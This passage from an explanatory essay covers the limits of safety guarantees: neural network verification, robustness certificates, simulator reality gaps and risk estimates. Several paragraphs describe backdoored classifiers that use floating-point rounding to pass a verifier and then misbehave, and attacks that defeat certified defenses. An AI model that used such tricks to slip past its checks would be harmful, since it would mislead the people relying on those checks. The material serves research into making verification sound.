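This is never negative as long as the brakes deliver at least 0.3g. On ice they don't, so h falls and the second condition fails.

A Lyapunov certificate shows that a system settles at a target, such as a steady hover for a drone. It uses a function V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after each step the system takes, like the energy of a marble rolling to rest at the bottom of a bowl.

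For complicated machines, researchers train neural networks to serve as h or V, and a verifier then checks the conditions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how well current tools do this. On safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables, the best tools proved 6 of the 12 queries and found counterexamples to the other 6. On 80 queries about the stability of a simulated drone, two tools proved 68 and refuted 12. A counterexample shows that the certificate fails, but the drone would not necessarily crash.

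The drone proofs depend on a further approximation. To make the problem easier for the tools, its designers replaced the equations of flight with a small neural network trained to imitate them, so the proofs apply to a drone that flies exactly as this network predicts. Applying them to a real drone would require bounding the network's error and including it in U. The check also treats the drone's state as known, so U would have to include sensor errors too.

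### Robustness certificates for image classifiers

An image classifier can give a different label when an image changes in a way people can't see. A robustness certificate guarantees that the classifier gives the same label to every image within distance r of a given one. This distance is often the largest change to any pixel, or the straight-line distance over all pixels.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, describes a quick way to compute one. The classifier gives each label a score, and its margin is the gap between the top score and a competing one. If the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance, the label is safe whenever

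margin > L · r

Suppose "pedestrian" scores 7 and "mailbox" scores 4, so the margin is 3, and L is 10. For r = 0.25, the margin can shrink by at most 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, so the label can't change. For r = 0.35, the bound is 3.5 and the check fails, but the label may still be safe because L is usually an overestimate.

Other verifiers start with the allowed range of each pixel and calculate a range for every neuron, layer by layer. These ranges form a sound overapproximation, a model that allows everything the real system can do, and usually more. If x lies between 0 and 1, simple interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. When the ranges are too loose to show whether the property holds, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and checks each one. A complete verifier always finds a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time. But *The Misery of Mechanistic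 Interpretability* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and tools for large networks usually leave some questions unanswered.

The size of network that verification tools can handle has grown quickly. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake verified a network with over 100,000 units, then a record for complete verifiers. In the 2026 competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled all 18 queries about VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of these queries were easy because they let only one pixel change. Murray cites recent work that applies the margin check to even larger models, with billions of parameters.

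Architecture matters as well as size. α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 queries on two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes bounds for attention, which combines information from different words, in the first two layers of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. A guarantee about GPT-2's answers would have to cover all its layers.

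Like proof checkers, verifiers have bugs. In one competition, the tool ACT listed all 200 transformer queries as proved, far more than the winner did. Those results may be correct, but a false proof could easily go unnoticed because the test's designers had removed every image for which they could find a counterexample. On the other tests in the main track, ACT received ten penalties for incorrect results or missing counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that others can check.

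### What a larger set costs

The robot's engineers could extend U to cover ice. To stop within 1 meter, the robot would then have to slow to 3.2 kilometers per hour at a grip of 0.05, or 1.5 kilometers per hour at a grip of 0.01. It would have to drive that slowly in July too, unless a monitor could reliably detect ice. If U includes zero grip, no speed above zero is safe, so the only solution is to keep the robot parked.

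Image classifiers show the same trade-off. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories. A network trained to withstand changes of 2 brightness steps out of 255 in every pixel labeled 83.5 percent of ordinary test photos correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0 percent. A network with the same architecture, trained for changes of 8 steps, labeled 57.2 percent correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5 percent. Training for changes four times as large therefore lowered accuracy on ordinary photos by 26 percentage points.

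Robust Markov decision processes apply the worst-case approach to sequences of decisions. In an ordinary Markov decision process, each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. In the robust version, the planner knows only that the probabilities P belong to a set U, and looks for the policy π, or rule for choosing actions, that achieves

max over π of (min over P in U of the expected total reward)

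Suppose a delivery by a steep shortcut is worth $5, one by the main road is worth $3, and a fall costs $1,000. If the chance of a fall is 0.1 percent on the shortcut and zero on the main road, the shortcut is worth $4 on average and the robot should take it. If the chance on the shortcut could be as high as 0.5 percent, the shortcut is worth nothing on average in the worst case, and the robot should take the main road. If U also allows a 1 percent chance of a fall on the main road, that route could lose an average of $7 per delivery, so the best policy is to stay in the depot. The guarantee covers only average reward, so a robot can follow the best policy and still fall, as it could on the shortcut in the first case.

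### Changes outside the certified distance

A certificate for a small distance r doesn't cover many changes that people would consider harmless. Ghiasi and colleagues exploited this in *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) with the Shadow Attack. It makes changes to an image that are large in total but still look natural, and searches for a version that the classifier mislabels and also certifies with a large radius. The certificate is mathematically valid because small changes to the altered image don't change its label, even though that label is wrong.

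A certificate only shows that an image gets the same label as its neighbors, so a "certified robust" label can still be wrong, though a user might easily read the phrase as "correct". *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) adds that a certificate can help an attacker, who can skip the certified region when searching. An attack that used this information found the smallest successful changes 74 percent more often than comparable attacks.

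### Rounding errors

A guarantee can fail even inside U if the computer's arithmetic differs from the arithmetic in the proof. Most verifiers model a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In the common 64-bit format, which keeps about 16 digits, (10¹⁷ + 1) − 10¹⁷ gives 0 because rounding drops the 1, while the same terms in a different order, (10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷) + 1, give 1.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard were the first to show that rounding can make a complete verifier issue false robustness certificates. They looked for images almost exactly at distance r from a change of label, where a tiny error determines the answer, and found counterexamples for two verifiers.

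In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) used rounding to hide a much larger failure. They added a backdoor to a classifier of handwritten digits. If the top left pixel is more than 5 percent bright, the network shifts its answer by one, so it reads a 3 as a 4. The switch is a neuron that calculates 10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷ + 1. The running network adds the 1 last, so the switch works. Tjeng and colleagues' verifier relied on software that lost the 1 in rounding, so it treated the switch as permanently off. It calculated that 4.38 percent of test images were vulnerable to small changes, the same as before the backdoor, when in fact all of them were vulnerable.

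Zombori and colleagues also found a defense. Randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion disables the switch about half the time. In a network where the switch survived, the verifier detected the backdoor for 98.3 percent of test images. But the researchers expect that other numerical attacks are possible, and argue that a reliable verifier must model every detail of the calculation, including the order of additions.

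That is difficult because the order can vary between machines, and even between runs on the same machine. *TAO* (2025) notes that developers can eliminate this variation, but doing so takes a lot of engineering work and makes computation considerably slower. Murray describes an attack by Szász and colleagues in which a feature of the computing environment, such as its numerical precision or order of additions, triggers the backdoor. Such a network could pass verification and behave well on the developer's computer, then misbehave on the customer's.

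Rounding errors can also make the margin check issue false certificates, although it seemed less vulnerable because its conservatism might absorb small errors. Murray tested a formally verified version of the check. On ordinary networks, a search found no false certificates at useful distances. Murray then modified the digit classifier by adding a million to every neuron in one layer and canceling the effect in the next. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but it leaves large rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. The modified network was still 98.3 percent accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the certified distance that got a different label. A similar change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates.

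Murray's repair is to calculate a bound E on the rounding error and require

margin > L · r + E

The repaired certifier rejected every false certificate Murray had found. The share of images it could certify fell only from 95.7 to 95.5 percent for digits, but from 46.1 to 18.9 percent for CIFAR-10. Measuring the network's rounding errors in advance raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 33.0 percent. The certifier certified nothing with 16-bit numbers, which large networks often use to save memory. The proofs behind the method are machine-checked, but the certifier is an unverified Python program.

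Rounding errors, like bugs in proof checkers, are dangerous mostly when someone exploits them deliberately. The worst failures all came from networks designed to deceive a verifier, so rounding matters most to a regulator who has to certify a network from a company that would profit if it passed.

### The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu advises drones which way to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice with a Markov decision process and stored it in a huge table. In an early prototype, 45 small neural networks replaced the table and took up about a thousandth of the space. These networks have become a standard test for verifiers.

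Most properties that researchers check concern a single piece of advice. For instance, the network should command a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The usual set has 186 queries, some of which once took days or never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all of them with a limit of about two minutes per query, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

Proving that a network commands a turn does not prove that the aircraft will miss each other, because that also depends on how the drone moves and what the network advises a second later. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the whole control loop. They generously assumed that the sensors were perfect, the drone followed advice instantly, and the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed. They worked backward from near collisions,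 in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, to see whether any could follow from a normal starting position. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the networks' inputs to a grid.

They usually found a near collision within a minute, and the original system without rounding had the same failures. In one case, the drone was already moving out of the other aircraft's path when the system turned it back into danger.

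Bak and Tran then looked for conditions in which the system was safe. With rounded inputs, they proved safety for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. Those speeds are roughly the speed of sound, so the proof is of little use for most drones. The original system could fail again at 964 feet per second.

Even at the proved speeds, the guarantee doesn't cover faulty sensors, slow responses or other aircraft that turn. Bak and Tran could not add every possible maneuver to U, because a slow drone can't escape a faster aircraft that is trying to hit it, whatever the network advises. Someone has to decide which maneuvers to expect from other pilots, and the guarantee depends on that judgment.

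Within its assumptions, though, the worst-case search was much more thorough than random testing. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters in which the aircraft's altitudes were converging, under the same ideal conditions. Only about one in 20 million ended in a near collision. None of those involved a drone flying faster than 343 feet per second, so random testing would have given no hint of the failure at 964 feet per second.

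## Which real failures do simulators miss?

Bak and Tran's simulated drones had perfect sensors and followed advice instantly. Simulators for driving software are usually more detailed, with noisy sensors, slow brakes and other road users. They can still miss a failure, either because one of their models is inaccurate or because they leave something out. Engineers can measure an inaccuracy by repeating a test in the real world, but this reveals an omission only if the real test happens to include what the simulator left out.

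### How a simulator reaches a verdict

Suppose engineers want to know whether the delivery robot would hit a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. A physics-based simulator advances time in small steps, say 20 per second, so a robot moving at 6 kilometers per hour covers about 8 centimeters per step. Each step has five parts:

1. **Scene.** The simulator sets out the sidewalk, the van and the lighting. It leaves out puddles and loose gravel unless somebody has modeled them.
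2. **Actors.** It moves the pedestrian along a script or by simple rules. Real people hesitate, and some of them walk up to the robot to look at it.
3. **Sensors.** It calculates what the robot's camera and distance sensor would record. Glare, reflections and dirt on the lens take a lot of work to reproduce, so it approximates or ignores them.
4. **Control.** The robot's own software receives these readings and chooses a steering angle and a speed. It often runs on a desktop computer, where delays differ from those on the robot.
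5. **Dynamics.** The simulator works out how the robot moves, using its weight, its motor and a formula for the grip of its tires.

Each step starts from the position reached in the previous step. At the end, a rule such as "fail if the robot touched the pedestrian" is applied to the record to decide whether the robot passes the test. A robot that blocks an ambulance without touching the pedestrian would pass the test under that rule.

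Because each step depends on the last, small errors can grow. If the simulated robot's heading is off by 1 degree, it is 17 centimeters off course after 10 meters. Its camera then has a slightly different view of the street, which may lead to a different decision. Feedback can also shrink errors, since software that detects it is off course will steer back.

In their October 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues call it false confidence when a simulator passes a system that fails in reality, and a false alarm when it fails a system that works. False alarms waste engineers' time, while false confidence lets a faulty system onto the street. A single agreement rate can hide which error a simulator makes. If 10 of 1,000 scenarios end in a real failure, a simulator that passes everything agrees with reality 99 percent of the time but misses all 10 failures.

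### A small car and its digital twin

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, measured both kinds of error. It compared a small indoor car with its digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and its track, using two driving systems. One was a neural network that steers directly from camera images and was trained on about 180,000 images of real driving. The other was modular, with separate programs to detect obstacles with a depth sensor, plan a path and follow it.

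They tested each system in four ways:

- In pure simulation, everything except the driving software was simulated.
- With simulated sensors, the real car drove on the real track but received the simulator's images and depth readings.
- In mixed reality, the real car used its own sensors, and the researchers inserted simulated objects into the readings.
- In real tests, nothing was simulated.

A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. On an easy course with obstacles on straight stretches, neither system failed in any of the four runs. A harder course had one obstacle on a bend and another just after it. The researchers also used a second room with a different track and an unfamiliar background.

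| Failed runs | Real | Pure simulation | Simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Neural network, second room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, second room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

Pure simulation reproduced none of the seven real failures and produced five that did not occur in the real tests. Mixed reality produced the same number of failures as the real tests every time. Its collisions on the harder course also happened in the same place as the real ones, while the car with simulated sensors hit a different obstacle.

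The images probably caused the neural network's false alarms. On a similarity scale where identical pictures score 1, simulated images of the obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones, and mixed-reality images scored 0.93. The network had learned from real images, so the simulated ones were unfamiliar to it. In the second room, the real background was unfamiliar, and the researchers think the simulator didn't reveal this because its visuals stayed the same.

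Lambertenghi and colleagues could isolate the cause of the modular system's failures. They repeated the harder course but gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles instead of sensor readings. All eight real runs and all eight simulated runs then succeeded, so the four real failures had come from perception. The simulator had missed them because it supplied ideal readings.

The twin's movements were inaccurate too, but these errors mattered less. Given the same throttle commands, it traveled 30 percent farther than the real car, and its left turns were 45 percent tighter. Yet with true obstacle positions, the simulated path differed from the real one by only 0.25 meters, compared with 1.37 meters before. Using the real car's motion with simulated sensors removed nearly all the movement errors, but the verdicts were still wrong. One likely reason is that the software keeps checking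 the car's position and corrects a poor turn, but it can't steer around an obstacle it hasn't detected.

There were few runs. If four failures fell at random among the modular system's eight real and eight simulated runs, all four would fall in the real runs about 4 percent of the time. The neural network's five false alarms are harder to attribute to chance, since the same calculation gives 0.4 percent.

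The tests with a small indoor car also left out things that matter on a road, such as moving obstacles, traffic and weather. The researchers note that a small car may not capture the effects of suspension or weight distribution, and that their simulator's graphics were not fully photorealistic, which may have exaggerated the role of perception. They expect similar problems, to a different degree, with full-size vehicles and industrial simulators. Mixed reality is only a partial remedy, because it needs a real car driving in real time and so can't run a million deliveries overnight.

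### How much of the gap researchers measure

An experiment like this follows an error from the sensor reading to the crash. It is unclear how many other studies do. Of the 235 studies in the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 179 propose a way to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. The reviewers sorted the measurements into four main families: what the sensors record, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies used measurements from at least two families, nine used at least three, and three used all four. Safety outcomes were measured in 34 studies.

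Even a study that measures all four may not show whether simulated and real tests give the same verdict. It could report that the images are 20 percent more realistic and the braking distances 10 percent more accurate, but not whether any verdict changed. More realistic images may not change how the car drives, while a slight delay can turn a pass into a fail if the car was only just stopping in time. Researchers have to run matching tests in simulation and in reality, then count how often the car passes in simulation but fails in reality, and the reverse.

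The effect of perception on test results also matters for safety ratings. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars in Europe, combines virtual tests with physical checks, and its virtual procedure allows idealized perception. The small car's modular system would have looked flawless with idealized perception, but it failed half its runs on the harder course when it used its own sensor.

Companies report similar difficulties. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine experts at nine companies in six countries. The experts considered perception especially difficult to test because shadows, lighting and sensor behavior are hard to reproduce. They judged a simulator by its purpose, so one good enough for testing a planner may be useless for testing a camera system. Some problems appear only after simulation, for example when a neural network behaves differently after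 engineers shrink it to fit the car's computer.

None of the nine interviewees reported an established method for deciding when a set of scenarios is realistic or complete enough. Seven were contacts of the research team, and all nine described their own work, so the interviews show that these problems exist but not how common they are.

#### Asking several simulators

A cheaper check is to run the same test in more than one simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) reports a case in which the same lane-keeping software, on the same 70-meter road with three bends, stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in two others.

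MultiSim searches for roads on which driving software fails in two simulators at once, then checks the results in a simulator it didn't use for the search. On average, 70 percent of the failures it found were valid, compared with 65 percent for an earlier method that used several simulators and 47 percent for searches that used one. The rate varied widely between driving systems. For one system the best pair of simulators reached 99 percent, but for another the same pair reached only about 25 percent.

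"Valid" here means that the simulators agreed. Sorokin and colleagues ran no physical tests, and simulators can share a mistake just as proof checkers can. If all of them draw clean lane markings, none will show what the software does when the paint has worn off. The method also favors failures that every simulator reproduces, which should reduce false alarms but could increase false confidence. A real failure that only the most accurate simulator can reproduce would look like a quirk of that simulator.

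### Randomizing and calibrating

Engineers have two standard ways to deal with a simulator whose settings may be wrong. In calibration, they measure the real machine and adjust the settings until the simulation matches. In domain randomization, they vary the settings from run to run because they don't know the right ones. For example, they might draw the robot's tire grip from 0.3 to 0.8 and change the weather, lighting and load. A robot that learns to drive under all these conditions is less likely to depend on any one of them. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that developers typically use domain randomization for software trained only in simulation, while driving systems learn from real data.

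Calibration and randomization change only the settings that the simulator has. For example, the real small car's turning radius averaged 1.79 meters to the left and 1.14 meters to the right. Subtracting the reported errors gives its simulated twin a radius of 0.98 meters in both directions. The researchers suspect that the twin was calibrated on right turns. If it has a single setting for steering, no calibration can match both directions. Randomizing that setting wouldn't help much either, because every simulated car would still have the same turning radius in both directions.

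A simulator can also include every relevant setting and still vary them in the wrong way. Suppose the robot company does simulate lost network connections, and disconnects each robot independently in one run out of 1,000. The chance that a given group of forty robots all lose their connections in the same run is then

(1/1,000)⁴⁰ = 10⁻¹²⁰

so it will never come up. At the street festival, one overloaded phone network disconnects all forty. The designer thought of the lost connection but didn't think of a common cause.

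### Simulators that learn from recordings

A learned simulator, often called a world model, is a neural network that engineers train on recordings to predict the next camera image from the previous images and the robot's latest action. It has no formula for grip or gravity. The robot's software uses the predicted image to choose another action, and the network predicts again.

A learned simulator can reproduce the glare on wet cobblestones even if nobody thought about glare, as long as its recordings contain enough of it. Like counting failures in trials, it can cover things that nobody has listed. But it depends on its recordings the way a hand-written simulator depends on its programmers. If nearly all the recordings show a robot arm picking things up successfully, the network may learn to predict that the arm will succeed.

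*DreamTrue* (2026) reports this kind of false confidence in learned simulators, which it tested by having them predict the results of 240 action sequences from four robot control programs, or policies. Existing simulators tended to show completed tasks after the robot had failed to grasp the object. A line fitted to their predictions implies that a policy that never succeeds would appear to succeed almost 9 percent of the time. The paper's own simulator reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The correct answers came from a conventional simulator, so neither figure measures agreement with reality.

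#### Comparisons with real robots

At first glance, simulated results seem to agree closely with real trials. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested a learned simulator on six policies, each with the same 90 real sessions. The simulator used the first image and the policy's actions to predict the remaining images, and a language model judged whether the task had succeeded. Across the six policies, predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983. The actions were given in advance, so the policies couldn't react to the simulator's mistakes. *RoboWorld* (2026) let eight policies react to the predicted images, and its ranking still closely matched a leaderboard of real trials. The evaluation took 100 hours on one high-end graphics chip.

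A simulator's predicted success rates can be wrong even when they correlate highly with the real ones. If three policies really succeed 20, 40 and 60 percent of the time and a simulator predicts 50, 60 and 70 percent, the correlation is 1. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, finds that predicted success rates don't always match real ones but are useful for ranking policies. A ranking is enough for a company to choose between two versions of its robot, but it needs the real success rate to decide whether either version is safe enough.

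Simulators predict the outcomes of single attempts less reliably than average success rates. In *WorldLine* (2026), the best of several learned simulators correctly predicted success or failure for 74 percent of attempts. A simulator with that accuracy can still predict the average very accurately, because its errors can cancel. If 50 of 100 attempts really succeed and the simulator misjudges 13 successes and 13 failures, it is right about only 74 attempts but predicts a success rate of exactly 50 percent.

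Safety engineers need to know how and when a robot fails, and errors about that don't cancel so easily. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven learned simulators on this. In one example, a robot picks up a cloth and drops it, but the learned simulator shows it reaching for a basket instead. Both runs count as failures, so their success rates would match perfectly. An engineer who trusted the simulation would try to fix the robot's planning when the problem was its grip.

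Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes to a scene, such as moving an object, that made a policy's success rate drop. The learned simulators understated the drop in 95.2 percent of cases. On the same set of simulated two-armed tasks, their estimates of how often each type of failure occurs were off by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average. These figures again use a conventional simulator as the reference, but they suggest that learned simulators are least reliable near the point where a robot starts to fail.

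Good agreement may not carry over to a new policy either. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator adjusted to familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the simulator. The recordings show what happened after the actions somebody took, so the network has to extrapolate to what would have followed other actions. Some developers combine the two approaches. One driving system generates camera images with a neural network and leaves traffic and physics to conventional software, so it has the omissions of both approaches.

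### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. A photo caption in the report described one car as unable to detect the traffic lights, which suggests a failure of perception.

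Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's own account, gives a different explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation before it proceeds. The power cut affected nearly a third of the city, so many cars sent requests at about the same time. The requests backed up, and the delayed responses added to the congestion.

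Waymo had foreseen each part of this. It had a rule for dark traffic lights, and it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new. The company says the approach worked in smaller power cuts. But it hadn't prepared for the number of requests a large fleet would make in a large power cut.

A queue like this forms abruptly. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff can answer 10 requests a minute. At 8 requests a minute, hardly anyone waits. At 12, the backlog grows by 2 every minute, so after half an hour 60 cars are waiting and the latest will wait 6 minutes for an answer. In a simulation of one car at one dark intersection with a prompt reply, the car would pass every time, even with better physics or sharper images. A few lines of code that counted the requests would have revealed the problem.

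According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. This may be difficult for a company that treats every car as independent. Because of the same assumption, the forty robots never stopped together in simulation.

Waymo had an interest in presenting the incident as a problem of scale, and it didn't publish the number of requests or the length of the delays. Its account also doesn't mention simulation, so the case is evidence of a gap in the company's preparations as a whole, which may or may not have included simulating the fleet. Waymo later said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This should help in the next power cut, but not necessarily in a different event that makes every car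 send a request at once.

### The case for simulators

Simulation is still the cheapest way to find many faults, including some glaring ones. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven learned driving models on 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Each pair had a familiar route and a version with something new, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The models' success rates were 22.8 percent lower on average on the unfamiliar routes. In one scenario, a wall blocked the road, usually with a life-size picture of a road printed on it. The four best models, including one with a laser sensor that should have detected the wall, went from nearly perfect scores to zero.

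A rule-based driver that knew the position of every object lost only 1.8 percent, so the routes were possible to drive. Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that their results transfer directly to real roads, but a developer would want to know that a model drives into walls. The simulator made it possible to find this failure without damaging any cars, but someone first had to think of including a wall.

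Engineers can check a simulated failure by repeating it with a real vehicle, so they can catch false alarms one at a time. Simulated passes are too numerous to check in this way. Instead, a company can repeat a random sample of its simulated tests in the real world and use the differences to correct the simulator's estimate. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) does this with a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form,

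corrected rate = simulated rate + average of (real result − simulated result) over the paired tests

Suppose the delivery robot fails 2 percent of a very large number of simulated deliveries. The company picks 200 of them at random and repeats them on the street. The robot fails 8 of these on the street, compared with 5 in simulation. The average difference is 3/200, or 1.5 percentage points. Adding this to the simulated 2 percent gives a corrected failure rate of 3.5 percent. The correction is right on average however poor the simulator is, but a good simulator makes it more precise because the differences vary less.

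Simulation can greatly reduce the number of real recordings needed. *Sim2Val* (2025) paired recordings of real driving with simulated reconstructions of the same scenes. For estimating how close a car comes to other vehicles at intersections, 138 paired recordings were as informative as 807 real recordings alone. This was a favorable case because the simulator reconstructed scenes that had already happened, with the same driving software, and its results followed the real ones almost perfectly.

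The correction applies only to the conditions from which the company drew its sample. If none of the simulated deliveries takes place during a festival, none of the 200 real ones will either. The sample can also miss rare failures under ordinary conditions. Even if the robot never failed on the street after passing in simulation in any of the 200 pairs, the rule of three implies that false passes could still make up to 1.5 percent of deliveries. To show that the simulator misses fewer than one failure per million deliveries, the company would need 3 million paired deliveries without a miss. With 3 million real deliveries without a failure, it could show that the robot fails less than once per million deliveries, without using a simulator.

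## How much is a guarantee worth when its assumptions may be false?

Three million real deliveries would take the robot company years, so it will probably have to rely partly on a proof or a simulation whose assumptions might be false. A robot can be safe even if the argument for its safety is wrong, so it would be too cautious to count every false assumption as a catastrophe. Hardly any guarantee would be good enough by that standard.

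### A reported risk of one in a billion

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

where "|" means "given" and ¬A means that the argument is flawed. In their example the argument looks very solid, so they put the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand. They think the catastrophe is unlikely even if there is a flaw, and put that at one in a thousand too. The result is

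P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If a better calculation lowered the reported risk to one in a trillion, P(X) would hardly change.

A flaw rate of one in a thousand may be generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every journal got the scrutiny that the top ones do, and plenty of flawed papers never lead to a retraction. (Biomedical papers may be a poor guide to physics, let alone to machine-checked proofs.)

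When the reported risk is one in a billion, doubt about the argument behind it almost always raises the total, because practically any value of P(X|¬A), the risk if the argument is unsound, is higher than that. The objection that doubt could just as well lower the risk holds for a reported risk of 40 percent.

Ord and colleagues argue that the situation isn't hopeless even though every argument might be flawed, because a second, independent argument covers some of the cases in which the first one fails. Their example is a 2008 analysis of whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could make dangerous black holes. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have done visible harm. If they were both stable and neutral, the long lives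 of white dwarfs and neutron stars would rule out the kind that grows quickly.

The formula's weak point is P(X|¬A), which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest term to estimate. They thought putting it below 0.15 percent for the collider would be too bold without a substantive argument, but they also had no evidence that it was higher than that.

### Theory, model and calculation

To make P(A) easier to estimate, they split it into three parts:

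P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

T means the background theory is adequate, M means the model built from it is adequate, and C means the calculations are correct. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose, as Newton's mechanics is for a delivery robot.

Calculation errors are common even when people are careful. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them.

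The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was a theory failure. He calculated 20 to 40 million years from the rate at which the planet loses heat, before anyone knew that radioactive decay adds heat. Of these cases, this is the closest to an unknown unknown, since no colleague could have told him about the missing heat source.

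A machine-checked proof helps by raising P(C) nearly to 1, but it doesn't raise the other two factors, so the robot with larger wheels still exceeds the speed limit.

An argument with many steps can go wrong at any of them. Before physicists switched on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator, an analysis put the risk that it would create a planet-destroying form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. That argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent.

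The argument did have a flaw. It relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies under bombardment by cosmic rays, but nobody could have observed a universe in which their own planet had been destroyed, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected bound, below one in a trillion per year, was lower than the original, so the conclusion still held even though the argument was unsound. This is only one case, but it shows that P(X|¬A) can be very small.

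### The error term in a test record

The same formula applies to a tail estimate. If the estimate is based on a test record with no failures, A means that the trials were independent, that conditions in use match the trial conditions, and that somebody would have noticed a failure.

ISO 21448, a safety standard for automated driving, uses a version of the rule of three to set how far a vehicle must drive without an incident. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) adds that this is valid only if the tests sufficiently cover the relevant hazardous scenarios, known and unknown. Engineers can't confirm that the tests cover the unknown scenarios, because they have no list of them to check against.

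Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, worked out what happens when an assessor doubts that the tests are independent. In one example, the assessor starts 75 percent confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to be confident that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, every success raises confidence in the 1-in-10,000 limit. If the assessor has some doubt, that confidence rises at first and then falls as more tests succeed.

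We should expect even a very good system to fail occasionally. If tests show no failures, they may be too easy, or the people running them may be missing the failures.

The exception is a system that might have no faults at all, because then a perfect record has an innocent explanation. Let θ be the prior probability that the system is faultless, φ the prior probability that successes tend to follow successes, and b the bound on the failure rate. As the clean record grows, the assessor's confidence in the bound approaches

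θ / (θ + (1 − b)φ)

With θ = 70 percent, φ = 10 percent and a tiny b, confidence levels off at 87.5 percent as tests of the same kind accumulate.

Since proofs and test records both have an error term, the company can compare them. The figures here are invented:

| Evidence | Risk if A holds, per million deliveries | Chance that A is false | Risk if A is false, per million | Total, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
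| Proof, in a well-understood town | 0 | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| A million clean deliveries | 1 | 5% | 100 | about 6 |
| Proof, in a poorly understood town | 0 | 20% | 100 | 20 |

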